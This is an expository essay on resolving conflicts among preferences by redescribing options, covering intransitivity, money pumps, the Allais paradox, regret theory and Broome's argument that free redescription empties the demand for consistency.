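# Resolving conflicts among human preferences by reinterpreting them, and the risks of doing so

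## When do preferences conflict?

A person's preferences conflict when no ranking of the options satisfies every preference. Suppose someone choosing a trip prefers the mountains to the beach, the beach to a city, and a city to the mountains. Whichever trip a ranking puts first, this person prefers another one to it. Decision theorists, who study how beliefs and desires should combine in a choice, have mostly treated this pattern as a fault, and the obvious fix is to drop one of the three preferences.

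A gentler repair keeps all three preferences and distinguishes the options more finely. Perhaps the city trip that beat the mountains was a visit to friends, and the city trip that lost to the beach was a week alone in a hotel. There were then four options all along, and the preferences fit a single ranking, from best to worst: the city with friends, the mountains, the beach, the city alone. This is an example of reinterpretation, which is any change in what one takes a preference to be about, so long as one still counts the preference as held. Writers on the subject call versions of it redescription, re-individuation, explication, or rescue, and they disagree about when it recovers what a person meant and when it replaces the real preference with a tidier one.

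### What a preference is

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a comparative evaluation that is subjective, meaning that it belongs to someone. "I like tea" doesn't express a preference by itself because it doesn't compare tea with anything.

Evidence about preferences comes from what people choose and from the rankings they state. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. But choices also depend on beliefs. A man who takes the stairs every morning may like the exercise, or he may think the lift is broken. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery. Asking people can reveal these preferences, but their answers can be vague or insincere, and sometimes contradict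 what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists now take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices.

Either way, it can remain unclear what the person was ranking, and reinterpretation relies on this kind of ambiguity. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives the example of someone comparing a batch of wood with a crate of bricks. Which one she prefers depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

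### Three conditions

A set of preferences is coherent if it meets certain formal conditions, which concern only how the preferences relate to each other. Someone who prefers a hangover to a good night's sleep is coherent if their other preferences are consistent with that one.

Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Sensible people can violate it when different considerations decide different comparisons. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar but can taste a difference of two. When she can't taste the difference, she prefers less sugar for her health, so she prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. Her preferences form a cycle, even though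 she has a decent reason for each.

Independence is the condition that a part shared by two gambles should not affect which of them a person prefers. For example, two raffle tickets might each have an even chance of winning an umbrella, and otherwise one wins a theatre seat and the other a restaurant meal. Someone who prefers the theatre should take the theatre ticket, and should still take it if the organisers replace the umbrella with a toaster on both tickets. More generally, if a person likes B at least as much as A, then for any C and any probability p, they should like a gamble that gives B with probability p and C otherwise at least as much as one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

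In the abstract hardly anyone objects to this. The French economist Maurice Allais found in the early 1950s that many people's choices violate it all the same. In the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory the problem has this form, with one ticket drawn at random from a hundred:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
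| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 because they do not want to risk ending with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. They also choose L3 over L4, because they may well end with nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth a little more risk. Yet the last column is the same for both gambles within each pair, and without it L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found this pattern of choices in 17 of 29 subjects in a 1974 experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017).

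Finally, preferences should not depend on how the options are worded. Psychologists call this condition descriptive invariance, and they call a change in choice caused by wording alone a framing effect. For example, a yoghurt that is 95 per cent fat-free contains 5 per cent fat, so a shopper who buys it under the first description but not under the second has ranked the same product in two ways.

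### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it will pay for nothing. Gustafsson's example is set in a dean's office in 1955. A lecturer holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean can also offer contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The lecturer prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500 in salary. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so the lecturer will pay to switch from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, losing $60.

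1. The lecturer pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. He pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. He pays $20 to exchange B for A.

He now holds the contract he walked in with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

As the entry on preferences explains, the argument assumes that the goods can be combined with money and that, whatever the person has already paid, he would still pay some sum for the next exchange. It also seems to assume that the lecturer never looks ahead. If he knows the whole sequence, he can see that the second exchange leads to the third, which would leave him with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he stops at C.

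Gustafsson answers by reordering the offers. The dean first proposes that the lecturer pay $20 to keep A for good. If he refuses, he may have B for good, free of charge. If he refuses that too, he may exchange A for C. Reasoning backwards, the lecturer knows that he would take C at the end, so the middle offer amounts to a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A less $20. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he knowingly pays to keep a contract he already had.

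He could also defend himself by saying that a contract he paid to keep, when he could have kept it for free, differs from the same contract without that history, and that he likes the one he paid to keep less. This is already a reinterpretation, and Gustafsson replies that without limits on such distinctions, no sequence of choices could ever count against anyone.

Even where the money pump argument works, it doesn't cover every violation of transitivity. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic version deals only with cycles. A coffee drinker might face a row of a thousand cups, each with one grain of sugar more than the one before. If she can't tell neighbouring cups apart, she may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first to the last. Her preferences violate transitivity, but they contain no cycle of strict preferences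 for a dealer to exploit.

### Does incoherence cost anything?

Intransitive preferences may do people little harm in practice. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched for research on money pumps. They found 107 articles, but no real person in them who had been continually exploited through intransitive choices.

Arkes and colleagues then turned to preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Suppose someone prefers lottery A but values it at $3 and lottery B at $5. A dealer can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she likes better, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles on the subject, only four tested whether people lost money in this or a similar way, and in those the reversals or their costs shrank with experience. In one, the reversal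 rate started at 33 per cent, halved after three rounds of trading, and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. Among hundreds of studies of framing effects, Arkes and colleagues found only some negotiation experiments with an indirect measure of cost.

They warn that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none, which deserves some weight because hardly anyone had looked. The four studies are also mixed evidence. People did lose money at first, and once they noticed, most of them changed their choices, roughly as a defender of coherence would predict. A laboratory also gives quick feedback on repeated choices, whereas most people choose a career only a few times.

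Evidence from outside the money-pump literature is mixed on whether people who choose consistently do better financially. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment on how consistently people choose. They found that a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, though something else may produce both. By contrast, Arkes and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment with more than 800 participants in which those who violated consistency over time and expected utility theory earned more on average than those who did not.

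They do think coherence is useful where it serves some further purpose. In one study, legal professionals read the DNA evidence in realistic rape cases, and 45 per cent found the defendant guilty when the evidence was given as conditional probabilities, compared with 32 per cent when it was given as counts of people. This difference matters because defendants have a claim to equal treatment.

If incoherence often does little harm, then removing a conflict is by itself a weak reason to accept a doubtful account of what someone wants.

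### Four ways to respond

One response is to give up a preference. The lecturer might decide that $1,000 is not worth two steps in rank after all. The entry on preferences lists this as a common way to manage conflict and connects it with reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting particular judgements and general principles to fit each other. Transitivity doesn't determine which preference he should change, since reversing any one of the three would break the cycle.

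Another response is to reject the condition. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that if speed matters most in comparing one pair of cars, safety in the next and beauty in the last, there is no reason to expect transitivity. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, likewise holds that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Arkes and colleagues describe a biological model in which intransitive choice keeps an animal alive. In winter the animal chooses between feeding patches that differ in the chance of food and the risk of a predator, and at certain levels of energy reserves its best choices run in a circle. Economists have also built many theories without independence since the late 1970s, though largely to describe how people choose, which leaves open whether people ought to choose that way.

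People can also live with the conflict, and often they have little choice. The philosopher Isaac Levi maintained that someone may stop deliberating and decide without resolving the conflict between their values. Arkes and colleagues describe an American physician, Merenstein, who explained the benefits and harms of prostate screening to a patient, in line with the evidence. The patient declined the test and later died of prostate cancer, and a court found the physician's residency programme liable for a million dollars. Merenstein then recommended screening to every male patient. He still wanted both to do his best for patients and to stay out of court, but he acted only on the second goal. People also can't check everything for consistency, since someone with 3,000 beliefs would have nearly four and a half million pairs to compare.

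The remaining response is to reinterpret the preferences. The philosopher John Broome would say of Temkin's cars that the context of comparison may or may not change how the buyer sees a car. If it does, the description of the option should include that change. Either way, transitivity holds. Donald Davidson went further and made transitivity a rule for interpreters. He argued that we should try to understand "preferred to" so that it comes out transitive, just as we do with "longer than".

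Reinterpreting preferences is attractive because it resolves the conflict without giving up any preference or any condition for consistency. But it requires a claim about what the preference was about, and that claim can be false. Critics add that unlimited reinterpretation could be used to excuse any choices.

### Where the meaning can shift

A meaning shift is the difference in content between a preference as first understood and as reinterpreted. It can come in at several places:

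- In the description of the options: "contract B" becomes "contract B, accepted after turning down a full professorship".
- In the words of the stated preference: "I prefer a dog to a cat" may mean a dog and no cat over a cat and no dog, or, from someone who already has a cat, both animals over the cat alone.
- In the word "better": a buyer who calls one car better than another may mean faster in one comparison and safer in the next.
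- In the concept that expresses the value: someone who wants a fair division of an inheritance may replace a loose idea of fairness with an exact one, such as equal shares or shares according to need.
- In the picture of the world behind the preference: a man who wants burial because he expects the resurrection of the body must ask what he still wants from it if he loses that belief.

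## How does redescribing the options remove a conflict?

Redescription reinterprets preferences by splitting one option into several. It adds a feature that the first description left out, such as regret, embarrassment, or the alternative that the person turned down. Two choices that seemed to involve the same option then involve different ones, so they can differ without conflicting.

Decision theorists routinely add features to options. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is one of the foundations of the subject, held that the description of a decision should include everything relevant. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the example of choosing between an Italian restaurant and an evening at home. If the diner cares about tiramisu, the description must include whether the restaurant serves it.

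### The polite guest

In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange, and the orange over a small apple. But when the host offers the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. The guest's preferences therefore seem to form a cycle.

The guest isn't confused about fruit. They like big apples, but they don't like taking the bigger of two apples and leaving the host the smaller. "The big apple" covered two different outcomes, and once they are separate, all three choices fit one ranking, from best to worst:

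1. the big apple, leaving the host the orange
2. the orange
3. the small apple
4. the big apple, leaving the host the small one

Sen gave a similar example in which the number of options changes. Someone at a dinner table takes nothing rather than the last apple in the basket, but would take that apple if there were another beside it. This violates the usual conditions for consistent choice, because adding a second apple shouldn't make the first one better than nothing. But taking the apple leaves none for anyone else only when it is the last one.

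Hudík points out in *When x Becomes x′* that choices from two menus can conflict only if the options that appear on both menus really are the same. He adds that choice theorists have no systematic account of when options are the same, and have relied on intuition and modeling skill.

### Maurice's holiday

The philosopher John Broome built a similar case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. In Mamou's account, Maurice defends himself by saying that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home instead of going mountaineering. Nobody would think him a coward for staying at home instead of visiting Rome.

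So "home" splits into home after refusing Rome and home after refusing mountaineering. This changes his three preferences as follows:

| The choice | As first described | As redescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home over Rome | Home after refusing Rome, over Rome |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome over mountaineering | Rome over mountaineering |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering over home | Mountaineering, over home after refusing mountaineering |

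Maurice now ranks the options from best to worst: home after refusing Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home after refusing mountaineering. He would make the same choices as before, but his preferences are now transitive.

The split only works if Maurice cares enough about the difference. The new ranking implies that he prefers an ordinary week at home to one after refusing mountaineering, and if he were indifferent between them, the cycle would return. Suppose he gives an ordinary week at home 10 points, Rome 7 and mountaineering 4. Looking like a coward must then take more than 6 points off a week at home for him to prefer mountaineering. If it takes off 8, home after refusing mountaineering is worth 2 points and the ranking holds.

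This leaves it unclear what Maurice thinks of staying at home in general. Mamou applies Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to the case, in which the value of a broad description is the probability-weighted average of the values of the narrower ones it covers. With the points above, if Maurice thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that staying at home will make him look like a coward, "home" is worth 8 and beats Rome. At 50 per cent it is worth 6, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. At 90 per cent it is worth 2.8 and comes last. So "I'd rather go to Rome than stay at home" can be true or false of Maurice, depending on what he expects people to think.

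Splitting home isn't the only way to break this cycle. Mamou imagines a second traveller, Mauricette, who has Maurice's three preferences for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But when she could have stayed at home, being in Rome makes her homesick. In her case Rome is the option to split, which gives this ranking:

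1. Rome after refusing mountaineering
2. mountaineering
3. home
4. Rome after refusing home

An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell Maurice and Mauricette apart. Sen's guest presents the same problem, since he may not mind looking greedy but may enjoy giving the host the bigger apple. In that case, the small apple should be split into two options, because taking it is better when doing so is a kindness to the host. An observer can tell from the choices that some option must be split, but only the person's reasons can settle which one.

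### Tagging every option

There is a cruder method that works for any pattern of choices between pairs, and it doesn't require any knowledge of the person's reasons. It consists in tagging each option with the alternative that the person refused. Write "home-not-Rome" for staying at home after refusing Rome, and in general "x-not-y" for getting x after refusing y. The proof that this removes every cycle is short:

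1. A choice between x and y becomes a choice between x-not-y and y-not-x.
2. The outcome x-not-y can't appear in any other choice. If the person chooses between x and some third option z, the possible outcomes are x-not-z and z-not-x.
3. In a cycle, every outcome appears in at least two comparisons, because it beats one outcome and loses to another.
4. No tagged outcome appears in two comparisons, so tagged outcomes can't form a cycle.

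We can also easily write down a ranking that fits the person's choices. Each outcome they chose scores 1, each outcome they refused scores 0, and if they were indifferent between two options, both score a half. The person then always chooses the outcome with the higher score, and a ranking by scores is always transitive.

With Maurice's three options there are six tagged outcomes and three comparisons:

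| The choice | What Maurice takes | What Maurice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | home-not-Rome | Rome-not-home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome-not-mountaineering | mountaineering-not-Rome |
| Mountaineering or home | mountaineering-not-home | home-not-mountaineering |

No outcome appears twice in the table, so the three comparisons are unconnected. For n options there are n(n − 1) outcomes and half as many comparisons, so someone with ten possible holidays would have 90 outcomes and 45 unconnected comparisons. If people choose from larger menus, one can label each option with the whole menu, and the same argument applies.

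The proof uses no facts about Maurice and would work just as well for someone who chose by tossing a coin, which is a reason to be suspicious of the ranking. Before the tagging, anyone who knew that Maurice preferred home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering could use transitivity to predict, wrongly, that he would choose home over mountaineering. After the tagging, his first two choices give no clue about the third. The smaller split, with four outcomes, is more informative because Rome and mountaineering still appear in two comparisons each, and because it includes a claim about Maurice's fear of looking like a coward that might turn out to be false. Broome and others have asked whether people may split options as freely as the proof allows.

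### The Allais gambles

Redescription can also remove violations of independence. Allais's problem is often posed with larger sums than in the version given earlier:

| Gamble | Chance of $5m | Chance of $1m | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

People commonly prefer A to B and D to C, and this pattern is very common with the smaller sums too. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the version with $2,400 and $2,500 in 1979, 82 per cent of people chose the certain $2,400 in the first pair, and 83 per cent chose the gamble with the larger prize in the second.

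If a person's preferences satisfy independence, transitivity and a couple of more technical conditions, we can give each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble whose numbers have the higher average, weighted by probability. This average is the gamble's expected utility. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can let $0 be worth 0 and $1m be worth 1. Let $5m be worth v.

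The preference for A over B then means that

1 > 0.10v + 0.89,

so v must be less than 1.1. The preference for D over C means that

0.10v > 0.11,

so v must be more than 1.1. No number is both. Judging by the first choice, another four million would add less than a tenth of the value of the first million, and judging by the second it would add more than a tenth.

### How much regret?

Someone who makes these choices might reply that the two pairs don't contain the same "nothing". A person who chooses B and wins nothing has thrown away a certain million, and will feel terrible about it. A person who chooses D and wins nothing was probably going to win nothing anyway. Let r be the value of nothing after refusing a sure million, and leave everything else as it was. The preference for D over C still requires v to be more than 1.1. But the preference for A over B now requires that

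1 > 0.10v + 0.89 + 0.01r.

Rearranging this gives r < 11 − 10v, or in another form

r < −10(v − 1.1).

The contradiction has gone, because any v above 1.1 will do so long as r is low enough. How low depends on how much the person values the larger prize:

| Value of $5m (v) | Nothing after refusing a sure million must be worth less than |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | −1 |
| 1.3 | −2 |
| 2 | −9 |
| 5 | −39 |

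In the row where v is 1.3, if r is −3, B is worth 0.13 + 0.89 − 0.03 = 0.99. That is less than A's 1, and D's 0.13 is more than C's 0.11, so the values match both preferences. If r is only −1, B is worth 1.01 and the person should have chosen it over A. At this value of v, regret accounts for the choices only if it makes winning nothing worse by more than twice the difference in value between $1m and nothing.

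This is a lot of regret, and the person may not really feel that strongly. One test is a hypothetical drug that produces exactly the same misery in someone who has never refused $1m. With v at 1.3, the person should turn down a free gamble that gives a two-thirds chance of $1m and a one-third chance of the drug. Some people might, but anyone who would gladly accept it can't use this kind of regret to explain their choices. They could still say that they mind having been foolish, apart from how it feels, in which case the drug isn't a fair test.

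In the last row, where v is 5, the person values money in proportion to the amount, and the regret must be worse than losing $39m. The regret can be smaller with Kahneman and Tversky's sums, where the risky gamble in the first pair pays $2,409 on average, $9 more than the sure $2,400. Since the regret affects only one ticket in a hundred, for such a person it must be worse than losing $900, which is still a large sum compared with the prizes.

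The redescription also requires a particular kind of regret. In the table given earlier, one draw from a hundred tickets decides every gamble. Ticket 1 wins nothing under the riskier gamble in each pair and $2,400 under the safer one. A person who takes the riskier gamble and draws ticket 1 learns in both cases that the other choice would have won $2,400. If this knowledge causes the regret, it lowers the value of L1 and L3 by the same amount, and the contradiction returns. To explain the choices, the person has to say that they would regret giving up a certain $2,400 more than missing the same prize in a gamble they would probably have lost. Plenty of people may feel this way, but it is a more specific claim than "I would regret it". When Savage found that he had made these choices, he changed one of them instead of redescribing the options.

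### Regret theory

Some economists think regret is too important to add case by case. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell (1982) suggested that expected utility theory seems to fail because money alone doesn't sufficiently describe the outcomes. He rejected the idea that people depart from the theory only because they find consistency too hard. People often discover afterwards that another choice would have turned out better, and this can give them a sense of loss. Someone willing to accept less money to avoid that feeling will make some of the choices that look paradoxical. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a similar theory in the same year, and Bleichrodt and Wakker (2015), in *Regret theory*, argue that their paper was historically important.

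In a simple version of the theory, a person compares two gambles by looking at how much better or worse off they would be, for each possible result, than if they had chosen the other gamble. They weight each difference by its probability and add them up. The crucial assumption is that large differences count disproportionately. For instance, missing out on $200 might be three times as bad as missing out on $100.

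This assumption can produce cycles. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn that contains one red, one white and one blue ball, and the gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0 | $100 | $200 |
| Y | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| Z | $200 | $0 | $100 |

Suppose a difference of $100 counts for 1 and a difference of $200 counts for 3. Compared with Y, X is $100 worse on red, $100 worse on white and $200 better on blue. That makes −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, so the person prefers X. The same pattern holds for Y compared with Z, where the large difference is on white, and for Z compared with X, where it is on red. The person therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though all three gambles offer the same three prizes, each with a one-third chance.

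Redescribing the outcomes could remove this cycle. The $0 that X pays on red becomes "$0 while missing $100" when the alternative was Y, and "$0 while missing $200" when the alternative was Z. X is then a different gamble in the two comparisons, and the tagging proof applies. Bell leaned this way. He proposed keeping expected utility theory and explicitly including regret, and he thought the result might predict people's choices better and be a more convincing guide to what they should choose.

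But regret theory in its usual form describes outcomes only as amounts of money. X is then the same gamble whatever the alternative is, so the theory has to allow intransitive preferences. Both approaches assume the same psychology, but they differ in whether they treat regret as part of the outcome or as part of how the person compares outcomes.

One reason for the usual form is that an experimenter can see how much money a gamble pays but can't see regret. More importantly, the theory applies a single rule for how much each difference counts to every pair of gambles. If a difference of $200 counts for 3 in one comparison, it has to count for 3 in the next, so a person's choices can contradict the theory. Someone who is free to invent a new amount of regret for each choice could explain any set of choices.

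The Allais gambles show how this works. Suppose that having $1m rather than nothing counts for 1, $5m rather than $1m counts for 0.09, and $5m rather than nothing counts for 1.2. The last number is more than the sum of the other two because large differences count disproportionately. In the first pair, B has a 10 per cent chance of being better than A by 0.09, which contributes 0.009 in B's favour. A has a 1 per cent chance of being better than B by 1, which contributes 0.01 in A's favour. So the person narrowly prefers A.

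In the second pair, suppose that separate draws decide C and D:

| Result | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| D pays $5m, C pays $1m | 1.1% | 0.09 in favour of D |
| D pays $5m, C pays nothing | 8.9% | 1.2 in favour of D |
| D pays nothing, C pays $1m | 9.9% | 1 in favour of C |
| Both pay nothing | 80.1% | none |

The results in favour of D add up to about 0.108 and those in favour of C to 0.099, so the person prefers D. This is the Allais pattern, reached without treating one "nothing" as different from another.

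If a single draw decides both C and D, regret theory implies that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. If C pays on tickets 1 to 11 and D pays on tickets 2 to 11, D is better by 0.09 on ten tickets in a hundred, and C is better by 1 on one ticket. These are the same differences as between A and B. Regret theory can therefore explain the Allais pattern when the draws are separate, but not when the gambles share a draw. An experimenter could test this by changing only the tickets.

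Loomes and Sugden argue in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that whether these cycles expose people who feel regret to the money pump depends on how the theory treats choices among more than two options. They extend the theory to larger sets and show that, under the extended version, a person with intransitive pairwise preferences won't keep trading in a cycle and can't be pumped into bankruptcy. This is plausible in the urn example, because a person who considers all three gambles together can see that each one beats one rival and loses to the other by the same amount, so they have no reason to pay for an exchange.

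## Does free redescription empty the demand for consistency?

If people may redescribe their options however they like, every pattern of choice counts as coherent. The psychologist Amos Tversky raised this emptiness problem in *A Critique of Expected Utility Theory* (1975). He pointed out that whether people's choices contradict expected utility theory depends on how we describe the consequences of those choices. Without limits on these descriptions, a defender can always find consequences that satisfy the axioms, and we then learn nothing from the theory about how people choose or how they should. Counting only the money a person ends up with would avoid this, but it would leave out regret and much else that people care about.

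Broome raised the problem for transitivity in *Weighing Goods*, where he calls redescription "reindividuation". If Maurice may split "home" into two options, Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" He used the problem to attack a popular view of rationality.

### Broome's argument

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it wasn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean holds that no single preference is irrational in itself, but an incoherent set of preferences is. This view is common in decision theory. An extreme Humean accepts any set of preferences, even an incoherent one, so reason can then guide very little of what we do.

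In "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993), Broome answers that a Humean can't. Mamou reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering seem rational, but they aren't transitive.
3. If we split "home" into two outcomes, his preferences are transitive after all.
4. But if people may split outcomes in any way they like, transitivity rules nothing out.
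5. So there must be a limit, either on which outcomes count as different or on which preferences people may have between them.
6. A moderate Humean can't accept either limit.
7. So a moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or give up being a Humean.

Broome suggests two possible limits on redescription. One treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The alternative lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way.

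Broome says that the counting rule and the indifference rule amount to the same condition, and Maurice either breaks both or satisfies both. If staying at home is not cowardly, whatever he turned down, he breaks both. The counting rule treats home as one option, so his preferences run in a circle. The indifference rule treats it as two options that he must like equally, but he ranks one above Rome and the other below mountaineering. If refusing to go mountaineering is cowardly, he can rationally prefer a week at home after refusing Rome to a week at home after refusing mountaineering, so he satisfies both rules.

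A Humean can't accept either rule because both imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Suppose someone prefers a week at home after refusing Rome to a week at home after refusing mountaineering, though the two weeks are otherwise identical. If this preference fits with all their others, a Humean has no grounds for objecting to it.

Filipović (2024) argues in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that Broome's limit is also hard to apply. He imagines that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to real ones. For Broome, whether it is rational to distinguish the two weeks at home depends on whether feeling silly makes the week worse, but it's hard to decide that without already knowing whether Maurice is right to mind. And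 if he shouldn't mind, he could fairly ask why he should take the option he likes less.

A Humean might instead look for a limit based on what people actually care about. In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) imagines wanting the respect of an estranged brother and being offered surgery on the brother's brain that would produce it. Someone who refuses the offer still wants respect, but wants to earn it, so respect produced by surgery is a different outcome. Hubin thinks the description of an outcome should include everything that affects how much the person values it for its own sake. Outcomes that don't differ in this value can count as the same.

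This would stop people from splitting options by features they don't care about. But it only works if there is some way to tell whether they care.

### Asking Maurice what he cares about

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, finds Humeanism attractive and tries to save its moderate version. His test, as Mamou quotes it, is to ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares how mountaineering relates to that particular alternative. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed and didn't care, they are irrational after all.

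We can also ask Maurice whether he would prefer a week at home when the only alternative was Rome, or a week's mountaineering. Nobody could offer him this choice, because once mountaineering is available, Rome isn't the only alternative to staying at home. But he can imagine both weeks and say which one he likes better. Dreier calls this a non-practical preference. Filipović notes that Leonard Savage's theory already relies on similar preferences, since it compares acts that would lead to the same outcome whatever happened, and people can rarely choose such acts.

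Tagging every option with its alternative left Maurice's comparisons unconnected. Non-practical preferences connect them again. With "home" split in two, transitivity requires three preferences besides the ones that Maurice shows in his choices:

- home after refusing Rome, over mountaineering
- Rome, over home after refusing mountaineering
- home after refusing Rome, over home after refusing mountaineering

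If Maurice denies any of these, he violates transitivity, so the condition rules something out after all.

Mamou uses two other travellers to object. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice because she gets homesick in Rome. She would rather go skiing in the mountains than stay at home, whether or not she has just refused Rome, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her choices seem just as reasonable. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that after refusing Rome she is so relieved not to be homesick there that she prefers a week at home to a week's skiing. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks she does so for the wrong reason, since her feelings about Rome explain her choices.

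Mauricette's case may show only that we should ask her about Rome instead of home, since Rome is the option she needs to split. Mamou expects this reply and answers that people would then have to check every such comparison. Maurice's six tagged outcomes make 15 pairs, only three of which are choices he could face, and ten options would make 4,005 pairs. But someone who offers a particular explanation needs to check only the comparisons it affects. Alanis's case is a weaker counterexample, because if refusing Rome makes her week at home better, she does care about the alternative she refused.

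Filipović raises a more serious objection with the example of Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. He can easily add that he prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, and give every other answer that transitivity requires. He then passes Dreier's test, but his choices make no more sense than before.

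A Humean can respond to Herb. If he only wants a higher return, it shouldn't matter which shares he turned down, because Fiat pays the same either way. If he also cares about the pairings, then return isn't his only aim. In that case his preferences are absurd but coherent, and Humeans have always had to tolerate absurd preferences. But Herb can invent a feeling to explain any choice, and he loses nothing by giving the right answers about choices he'll never face.

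### Who supplies the description?

Philip Pettit suggested in 1991 that people want options because of their properties. In Mamou's example, John would like to go to the cinema tonight, but his mother wants his company and would be disappointed. Going out therefore has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. Decision theory starts with his attitude to the whole option and doesn't determine when two options count as the same. Pettit concludes that decision theory must rely on our everyday understanding of what moves people.

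Mamou finds this conclusion unconvincing because Pettit doesn't explicitly support it. But the idea of properties is useful because the same property can belong to many options. Refusing a climb, keeping quiet in a meeting, and putting off seeing the dentist can all be cowardly. Being a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen belongs to only one option in one choice. If Maurice explains a choice by cowardice, he commits himself to something about other choices, whereas Herb does not.

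Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theory tests whether preferences are coherent under a given description, which is assumed to include everything the person cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he spends the week, there are three outcomes and he is irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, there are four outcomes and he is rational. The two descriptions can't both be complete, but decision theory doesn't determine which one is. Mamou thinks that requires a separate theory of representation. He argues that moderate Humeanism only concerns preferences under a given description, so it leaves open whether there are limits on how people describe their options. He concludes that Step 6 of Broome's argument is false.

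Mamou's view also affects what we can say about framing effects. In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most prefer the gamble when told that 400 will die under the programme. Mamou points out that these choices are inconsistent only if being saved and not dying are the same thing to the people choosing, and decision theory can't establish that they are.

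This saves transitivity as a formal condition, but it mostly moves the emptiness problem to the stage at which people describe their options. Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeans might succeed there. Herb can insist that a complete description of his options includes the shares he refused. Filipović explains that this is so permissive because people would consult the same interests twice, first to describe the options and then to rank them, so their preferences would rarely turn out incoherent. If something other than their interests limits the description, we need a theory of what they may rationally care about, as Broome said.

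Filipović would define options as things a person can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives are, rather than splitting them in this way. Stealing $100 would still differ from receiving it as a gift, but a week at home would be the same whatever Maurice refused. Maurice's preferences are then reasonable and intransitive, so transitivity isn't a universal requirement of rationality. This avoids the emptiness problem but gives up transitivity, the condition that redescription was supposed to protect.

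### Regret, risk and what might have been

The emptiness problem also arises for independence. People who make the Allais choices can remove the conflict by saying winning nothing is worse after refusing a sure million. The philosopher Lara Buchak objects in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this can misdescribe what they care about. They may expect no regret and think winning nothing is equally bad whichever gamble they chose. They may care instead about a feature of the whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is or how widely its outcomes are spread.

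No single outcome has this kind of feature. We could add it by describing an outcome as "nothing, from gamble B", but an outcome described that way can't occur in any other gamble. Independence would then be as empty as transitivity is when every option has its own tag.

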